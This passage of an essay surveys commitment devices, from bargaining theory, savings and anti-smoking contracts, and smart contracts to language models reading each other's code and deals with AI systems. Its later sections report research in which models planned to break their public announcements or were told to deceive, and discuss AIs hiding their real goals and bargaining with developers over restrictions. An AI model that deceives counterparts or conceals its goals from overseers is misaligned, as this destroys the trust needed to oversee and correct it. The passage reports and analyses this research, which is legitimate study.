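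Any of these arrangements could make people bargain harder, much as insurance can make people careless. Suppose demanding 50 per cent of a pie leads to a clash 10 per cent of the time, and demanding 60 does so 30 per cent of the time:

| Demand | Expected share if a clash leaves you with nothing | Expected share if a clash leaves you with 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 45 | 47 |
| 60 per cent | 42 | 48 |

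The fallback makes the higher demand more attractive. People might therefore accept the fallback only if the other side demands what it would have demanded had they refused. This condition may not be enough, because someone might demand 60 per cent from everyone, including those who refuse the fallback, only because they expect most people to accept it. DiGiovanni leaves open whether to require the stricter condition that people demand only what they would have demanded had they known the other side would refuse. The two sides may also disagree about which improvement to use, which would recreate the original problem.

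DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that hasty commitments could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI from ever changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

### Giving each side time to withdraw

The boomerang protocol is a proposal that lets people back out of a clash. It requires a shared system for registering commitments, such as a blockchain or an international body, and has three main rules:

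- A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
- Before the delay ends, the person who made the commitment submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it, and reveals the decision afterwards.
- A later commitment's sealed decision can depend on what happens to an earlier one, but not the other way round.

Suppose the delay is a minute, and Alice and Bob both commit to going straight in a game of Chicken, Alice one second before Bob. Bob hasn't seen her commitment, so without the protocol they would crash. The delay gives him most of a minute to notice the clash and submit the decision "withdraw if Alice keeps hers". Alice submits "keep". When the delay ends, her commitment becomes binding and his lapses, so he swerves and loses 1 instead of the 10 he would have lost in a crash.

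The decisions have to be secret, because otherwise Alice and Bob would race to announce that they would keep their commitments. The system therefore lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. Another rule lets an earlier commitment depend on a later one if both sides agree, so that Bob can use the delay to offer Alice a better deal.

There is still a race to register first, but the loser can now back down. The harder problem is that people can still make commitments outside the system, and those who are good at it have a reason to. Bob could also refuse to withdraw, hoping that Alice would be too frightened to go ahead. The protocol makes this less tempting, since both know who registered first and only Bob can make his decision depend on hers.

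### Which games absolute commitments change

In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) ask when the ability to commit makes a difference. An absolute commitment is one that a player can't revoke and that can depend on the content of other players' commitments. Smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, can work this way.

In the simplest example, one player has a coin and can give it to a second player or keep it. The second player can then choose to destroy the world. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin, because the threat to destroy the world is not credible. If the second player can commit to destroying the world unless given the coin, the first player hands it over.

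When commitments can depend on other commitments, one party can threaten to punish another for what it has committed to do. Each new British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear attack destroys the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine an enemy that can read the letters and has ordered its own submarines to attack if they call for retaliation. Promising to retaliate would then cause the attack it was meant to prevent. A prime minister who could commit first might instead declare that Britain would renounce retaliation if its enemies did the same, and would otherwise attack them.

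A game is "Stackelberg resilient" if letting players make absolute commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. Nobody can gain by committing first in such a game, so players have no reason to race to commit. A game is resilient if its ordinary equilibrium is already everyone's favourite outcome. Chicken is not resilient, because the first player to commit wins.

Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. Both are meant to do the same job, but only one is resilient. In the other, a seller can use a commitment to force the buyer to dispute the delivery of something they actually received, which costs the buyer a deposit. Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that if a game is resilient when a certain number of players can commit, it remains so when fewer can. There is a fast test for resilience in two-player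 games where both sides see every move. In general, however, testing for resilience is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, so designers can't expect to check every system before people use it.

### Agreements that have to be made early

Waiting can also make good agreements impossible. For example, you can insure your house against lightning only before lightning strikes it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this point to agreements made before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI would advance extremely fast.

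Suppose the United States and China each have a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree now to have 5,000 each. Forethought assumes that each country cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so that going from 10 to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then only as good as a certain 100 units, since

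½ × log(10,000) + ½ × log(1) = log(100)

Both countries should therefore greatly prefer the agreement. As one pulls ahead, it has less to gain from agreeing. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, its gamble is worth about 4,000 units and it should still accept an equal split, but at 95 per cent the gamble is worth about 6,300 and it should refuse.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption about values. A country that valued every unit equally would consider the gamble worth 5,000.5 units even at the start and would turn down the equal split.

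Forethought also discusses deals between individuals. Someone who would value wealth more if there are objective moral truths could agree to receive money if an AI arbiter eventually concludes that there are, and to pay if it concludes that there aren't. Both kinds of deal require the parties to be uncertain about the same future event. The parties can read each other's terms before they sign, so unlike the drivers in a commitment race, they won't accidentally commit to incompatible demands.

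The parties may still commit before they know enough about the world or their own values. Forethought suggests safeguards against this, such as expiry dates and conditions that void a deal. It considers agreements between major powers the most promising but also the hardest to achieve, because a country that is sure it can win has a strong reason to break the agreement, and no higher authority can stop it. The two sides could grow in step so that neither gets far enough ahead to be sure of winning, or use AI systems built to enforce the terms even against their makers, but nobody has tested such methods at this scale.

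The negotiations could also start a commitment race of their own. At even odds, each country would do better to accept anything above 100 units than to gamble. Each could therefore try to be the first to commit to taking 9,800 and leaving the other 200, and if both did, they would reach no agreement.

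## How commitments hold up among people, firms and AI systems

No higher authority holds a country to a treaty or a person to a resolution to save money. Economists have therefore arranged for an outside institution, usually a bank, to hold people to their commitments, and measured how well they keep them.

### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a real version of the lock that Strotz's saver might use. They and a rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 customers an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or balance the customer chose. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was the only reason to choose it. Even so, 202 people (28 per cent) opened one. Customers could withdraw early only with a hospital bill, a death certificate or proof that they had moved away, and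 nobody did so in the first six months.

After a year, average savings in the group assigned to the offer had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group, or 81 per cent of what people had saved before. That average includes people who turned the account down, so the effect on some of those who accepted must have been much larger. The effect was also very uneven. Half of the account holders never made a second deposit, and only six of the 62 who had chosen a target balance reached it within the year.

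Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a penalty instead of a lock. The same bank offered 781 smokers a contract to deposit money into an account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Only 83 people (11 per cent) signed. They deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time, and two-thirds of them failed the test.

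At twelve months, the researchers gave a surprise test with no deposits at stake. Smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, a large difference for such a stubborn habit. The control group's pass rate was between 9 and 15 per cent, depending on how one counts people who weren't tested.

It is less clear that the contract caused the higher quit rate. In the largest wave of the experiment, 49 of the 515 people offered the contract signed it, and nine of those 49 passed at twelve months. Those nine are 1.7 per cent of the 515, but the whole group beat the control group by 3 percentage points. So even if none of the nine would have quit without the contract, something else explains over a third of the gap. It could be chance, or, as Giné and colleagues mention, the offer alone may have encouraged people to quit. The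 research network J-PAL's summary of the trial, *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, adds that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money at stake and how much from the bank employees who called every week to collect it.

### Choosing a penalty that is too small

John (2016), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered half of a sample of 913 people on low incomes in the Philippines a savings account with a penalty they set themselves. Those who opened one had to make regular deposits towards a goal, such as school fees, and give the sum they had chosen to charity if they stopped. The offer raised average savings by 429 pesos in about four months, nearly three times the increase from offering an account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested. But of the 27 per cent who signed up, 55 per cent defaulted and lost 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

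John thinks that many people chose penalties too weak to keep them in the plan. Four in five picked the smallest penalty the bank allowed. Bad luck doesn't explain the dropouts well. If illness or lost work had been the main cause, people would have dropped out at various points, but most either stopped right after the opening deposit or finished the plan.

Strotz's person, who counts anything today at full value and anything later at half, can make this mistake. Suppose that paying an instalment takes away 10 units of pleasure on the day and brings 15 later. On the day, the person will weigh a loss of 10 against a gain of 7.5, so only an immediate penalty of more than 2.5 for not paying will get the instalment paid. People choose a penalty they think is just big enough, rather than an enormous one, because an emergency might force them to incur it. Their estimate of what is big enough depends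 on how well they know themselves.

| Weight they think they will give to later pleasure | Penalty they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 3 | They save and pay no penalty |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | They don't save, and lose 1.5 |
| 0.7 | None, since they expect to save anyway | They don't save, but lose nothing |

The person in the middle row does worst because they know enough to want a commitment but not enough to choose one that works. John's data fit this pattern. Among people with equally inconsistent preferences, those who were more aware of the inconsistency were less likely to sign up and, if they did, less likely to default. Conflict within households and over-optimism about future income may also explain some of the defaults.

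*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) gives a further reason to doubt that the people who choose commitments are the ones who need them. In the study, 1,248 members of an American gym chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more, so the obvious reason to take it is to make oneself go. Nearly half took it, and 64 per cent did when the threshold was eight visits.

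The researchers also offered $80 for coming *fewer* than a certain number of times, and 27 to 34 per cent of people gave up the certain money for that. Carrera and colleagues found that about half of the people who committed to going more also committed to going less, and it is hard to think of a self-control problem that both contracts would solve. Many people seem to misjudge what such offers are worth, or feel some pressure to accept them. When the researchers reminded members of their actual attendance and told them that people at this gym tended to overestimate their visits, fewer of them wanted contracts to go more.

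Carrera and colleagues use people's forecasts and visits to estimate that the average member gives later benefits a weight of 0.55 but believes the weight is 0.84. They calculate that people who took the contracts ended up $8 to $19 worse off on average, even after counting the health benefits of exercise. Some missed the target and lost the $80, while others put off going and then crammed in visits at the end. A small payment for every visit would have produced the same amount of exercise more efficiently. The loss estimates depend on a model of what exercise is worth to people, but being assigned to the 12-visit condition did add about 3.5 visits per member over the four weeks.

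People may know themselves somewhat better than such studies imply. Coutts and Toussaert (2025), in *Beliefs about Choice Reversals*, point out that researchers usually ask for a single prediction. Someone who sees a 40 per cent chance of doing all their planned work and a 60 per cent chance of doing less may predict the full amount, then look naive when they fall short. Coutts and Toussaert plan an experiment that asks 1,000 people how likely they think each outcome is. Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, propose asking people about their meal choices twice and by three methods, to find out how much of the demand for commitment is a mistake.

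### Central banks, contracts and constitutions

Governments can have the hitchhiker's problem even when they forecast perfectly and want only what the public wants. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will never build dams there. But people know that once there are enough houses, the government will want to protect them, so they build houses and the government then builds the dams.

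Their main example was inflation. Suppose that unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation is what people expected, and that each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point for a while. Suppose also that a central bank measures the harm to the public as the square of inflation plus four times unemployment:

| | Bank delivers no inflation | Bank delivers 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| People expect none | 20 | 16 |
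| People expect 2 per cent | 28 | 24 |

With these numbers, 2 per cent inflation does less harm than zero whatever people expect, and no other rate does better. People can work this out, so they expect 2 per cent and get it. The harm is then 24. If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation, the harm would be 20, with the same unemployment.

Kydland and Prescott suggested that legislators write the rules for economic policy and let changes take effect only after two years, by which time they would surprise nobody. Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint central bankers who dislike inflation more than the public does. If the banker in the example counts inflation twice as heavily, she will choose 1 per cent, and the harm, as the public measures it, falls to 21. Rogoff's proposal resembles Kavka's idea of handing the decision to retaliate to someone vengeful. The banker needs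 no willpower, because she does what she prefers. But she will also do less about a sudden recession than the public would like.

Firms mostly rely on contracts. Schelling's right to be sued lets a company borrow because a court will make it repay, but the parties to a contract can cancel it if both agree. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in 1990 how this can weaken a manager's incentive to work. The owners of a company tie her pay to profits so that she will work hard. After she has done the work but before the profits are known, she would prefer a safe salary, and the owners would gladly pay one slightly below her expected bonus. Both gain by replacing the contract, but if she foresees this, she has much less reason to work hard.

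One way to prevent renegotiation is to make a promise to many people. Government bonds issued under New York law traditionally required every bondholder's consent to any change in the payments. This made the promise firmer, but also made it very hard to reduce a debt that a country couldn't pay. In 2003, Mexico issued bonds that let a large majority of bondholders accept new terms on behalf of the rest, and such clauses have since become normal.

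Contracts also don't cover every case. The strips used to test the Filipino smokers turned from white to red depending on the amount of nicotine, but one client's turned blue, probably because of a tuberculosis medicine. The researchers counted this as a failure, while the bank refunded the client's money. Most people would approve, but a bank that can make this exception could also refund clients whose strips turned pink, which indicates nicotine.

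Constitutions have no higher authority to decide such cases. Jon Elster had once treated them as a society's version of Ulysses' ropes, but he raised two doubts about this in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). First, the people who write a constitution are often binding somebody else, such as their opponents or later generations. Elster quotes the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who claimed that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Second, a constitution may not bind at all, because a society has nothing outside itself to enforce it. Ulysses could rely on a crew with wax in their ears to keep him tied up, but the courts and armies that uphold a constitution belong to the society it is supposed to restrain.

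A constitution's limits on its own amendment can also fail because of their wording. Article V of the United States Constitution bars amendments that take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but it doesn't explicitly protect that rule from amendment. Some lawyers have concluded that one amendment could repeal the rule and a second could then end the states' equal votes. A clause that explicitly protected itself would close this gap in the wording, but it would still depend on judges being willing to apply it.

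### What a program can guarantee

A smart contract could hold a smoker's deposit without a bank employee who might make an exception out of pity, and neither party could stop it unless the code allowed them to. But it can act only on what the blockchain records, so somebody has to report the result of the smoker's urine test, and the commitment depends on that person reporting it accurately.

The code may also contain mistakes. In 2016, investors put money into The DAO, a venture fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. When someone withdrew money, the contract sent it before reducing that person's balance. Attackers wrote a program that requested another withdrawal as soon as each payment arrived, before the balance changed, and took about $50 million. Most of the people who ran Ethereum then agreed to change its records so the investors could recover their money. No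 party to the contract could have reversed the theft, but the community that maintained the blockchain could, much as a society can rewrite its constitution.

Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, can catch mistakes of this kind. It would not have prevented the 2022 collapse of TerraUSD, a digital currency, because the program worked exactly as written. Anyone could exchange one unit of TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of a second currency, Luna, which the system created as needed. But Luna was valuable only while people believed this commitment would hold. When they lost confidence, they rushed to make the exchange. The system created more Luna, so its price fell, and each later exchange required even more of it. About $45 billion in market value disappeared in under a week.

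Even proofs depend on software to check them. Tristan Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for errors in such software and found seven ways to make Rocq, a leading system, accept a proof of a false statement. Rocq's developers have since fixed these errors. Checking each proof with several independently written programs reduces the risk, because the programs are unlikely to share a bug.

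A commitment mechanism may work exactly as designed and still fail to achieve what people wanted from it. The savers in the Philippines could take home a locked box to which only the bank had the key, but a working lock didn't ensure that they would put money in the box. Ashraf and colleagues also point out that a customer with a target balance could escape the commitment without breaking any of the account's rules, by borrowing the missing amount from a friend for five minutes, withdrawing everything and repaying the friend.

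Program equilibrium assumes that the text each player reads is the program that will run. In practice, someone can show you one program and run another, or change it after you have looked. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, describe a partial remedy called a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a computer chip that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In outline, it works like this:

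1. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the program loaded into the sealed area.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that only a genuine chip can use.
3. The other party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program they inspected.

Researchers have extracted secrets from such chips by measuring how long operations take or tracking which parts of memory a program uses. Even a secure chip's signature only identifies the program that is running. It doesn't show whether the program's inputs are true or whether anyone will act on its output.

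Schlegel and Sun propose using this hardware to let an AI commit to forgetting. Someone selling a secret can't let a buyer inspect it first, because a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. An AI buyer could examine the secret inside the sealed area, under a program that erases it unless the sale goes through. If the AI refuses to pay, it loses the secret, so it will buy whenever the secret is worth more than the price. Human buyers can't make this commitment because they can't forget on purpose. Even with an AI buyer, the seller has to be sure that no copy has left the sealed area.

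### Language models that read each other's code

Knowing which program will run is useful only to someone who can understand it. In a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament, each program could read its opponent's code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing that code was so fragile that the top programs ignored it. Large language models are much better at reading code, so researchers have begun to run such games with them.

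Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could predict what a program would do. They gave models 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was still 84 per cent after they replaced every meaningful name in the code with gibberish, so it wasn't just recognizing famous strategies by their names. Models did worse on programs that act partly at random.

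An accuracy of 88 per cent is well above the thresholds in the hitchhiker's case and in Gauthier's evenly divided population. But if two programs each had to read the other correctly before both would cooperate, and their mistakes were independent, they would both cooperate only 77 per cent of the time. The question was also easier than the most important one in program equilibrium, which is how a program will treat an opponent that is reading it. However, these were models from 2025, and current ones are far more capable.

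In the second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds each. Before writing a new program, a copy could read its opponent's last one, and the programs could also read each other while playing. The researchers told some copies simply to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped.

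The deceptive copies took only slight advantage of the cooperative ones and did not clearly outscore their opponents overall. The programs examined each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, as the models settled on versions of tit for tat. Much of the cooperation therefore came from repetition, which makes cooperation possible even between players who can't read each other's code.

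Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate what would happen if more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximizers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative models and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, and which one emerged depended on the starting mix.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini write a program in response to another program's code, test it, and revise it using the errors and scores, with the two sides taking turns. In one game, each player got 11 if both chose their first option, but each lost 30 if one chose the first option and the other the second. Players who can't communicate tend to avoid the first option because of the risk. The programs settled on it immediately, and also found the best outcome in two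 other simple games. In a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, the programs' performance varied widely and got worse in the later stages, and some crashed.

In all these tasks, both players had the same goal, so neither had an incentive to break a commitment. The model had read the other player's code beforehand, so the final programs didn't read each other while playing. The results show that seeing another player's code helps with coordination, but they are not evidence that it makes promises credible between players whose interests conflict.

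Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested whether three leading models kept their word in six games played over ten rounds. In each round, the models wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The same model could always keep its word in one game and almost always break it in another. Models that broke their word had usually planned to do so before the announcement, and where deception was most common, this was true in more than 90 per cent of cases. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as non-binding, which gave some models higher payoffs than others from the first round to the last. A plain-language announcement is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do, unless one has tested that model in that kind of game.

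### Promises between people and AI systems

People may also want to make deals with AI systems. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny et al., 2025) discusses offering something of value to AIs whose goals differ from ours, in return for help they would not otherwise give, such as work on making AI safe. It identifies credible commitments by humans as a basic bottleneck. The AI is like the driver in the desert, because it has to do its part first and can't make the humans do theirs afterwards.

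Suppose an AI would lose 20 units of whatever it values by revealing its real goals, and people offer it 100 units to do so. It should accept if it thinks the chance of receiving them is above 20 per cent. If it thinks people are 30 per cent likely to keep their word, it accepts. But developers often test AIs with invented scenarios, and have published research on giving models false beliefs through fabricated training documents. If the AI thinks half of such offers are tests with no reward, the chance falls to 15 per cent and it stays silent. Developers could raise that chance by honouring offers made in tests too, or by keeping one channel of communication in which they never lie. They would have to give up some useful tests, and either measure would work only if the AI believed them.

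Current AIs can't sue someone who breaks a promise to them. Stastny and colleagues suggest setting legal precedents and discouraging people from lying to AIs. As a stopgap, Cleo Nardo has proposed that an AI name people it trusts to keep a promise that no court would enforce, and has suggested 16 well-known AI researchers as candidates. This could be set up quickly, but it depends on the character of a few people, who may die, change their minds or lack the power to deliver what they promised.

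Another proposal is to write human promises as programs that the AI can read. For example, a developer that has put an AI under tight restrictions might promise to lift them once it has earned enough trust. The staff who made the promise will eventually leave, and their successors may not feel bound by it. A program could specify the exact conditions for lifting each restriction and publish a notice when the AI had met them. Similar programs could record the source of any information given to the AI, or check that every copy of the AI was treated the same.

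The difficulties with smart contracts are worse here. "Enough trust" is much harder to define than a nicotine level. The program can report that the developer has broken the agreement, but it can't lift the restrictions unless someone has given it control of them. An AI sees only what people let it see, so it can't easily tell whether the program it has read is running anywhere. Signed messages from secure chips would help if the AI had reason to trust the chips. People could still break any agreement if enough of them wanted to, but a promise that one employee can cancel is much weaker than one that several governments would have to cancel together.

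The AI has to be credible too, and researchers have done little work on how to make it so. Reading its code wouldn't help much, because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters. Lin and colleagues point out that rearranging a network's internal units changes its list of parameters without changing anything it does. A secure chip could prove that a particular model was running, but this wouldn't show whether the model would keep its commitments as long as nobody can predict its behaviour from its parameters. People could instead pay in instalments as the AI delivers, though this works only for help whose quality they can judge.

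If an AI or the people who deal with it could prove that they will keep a promise, they could use the same technology to prove that they will carry out a threat. How to build systems that support promises without also supporting extortion is an open question.
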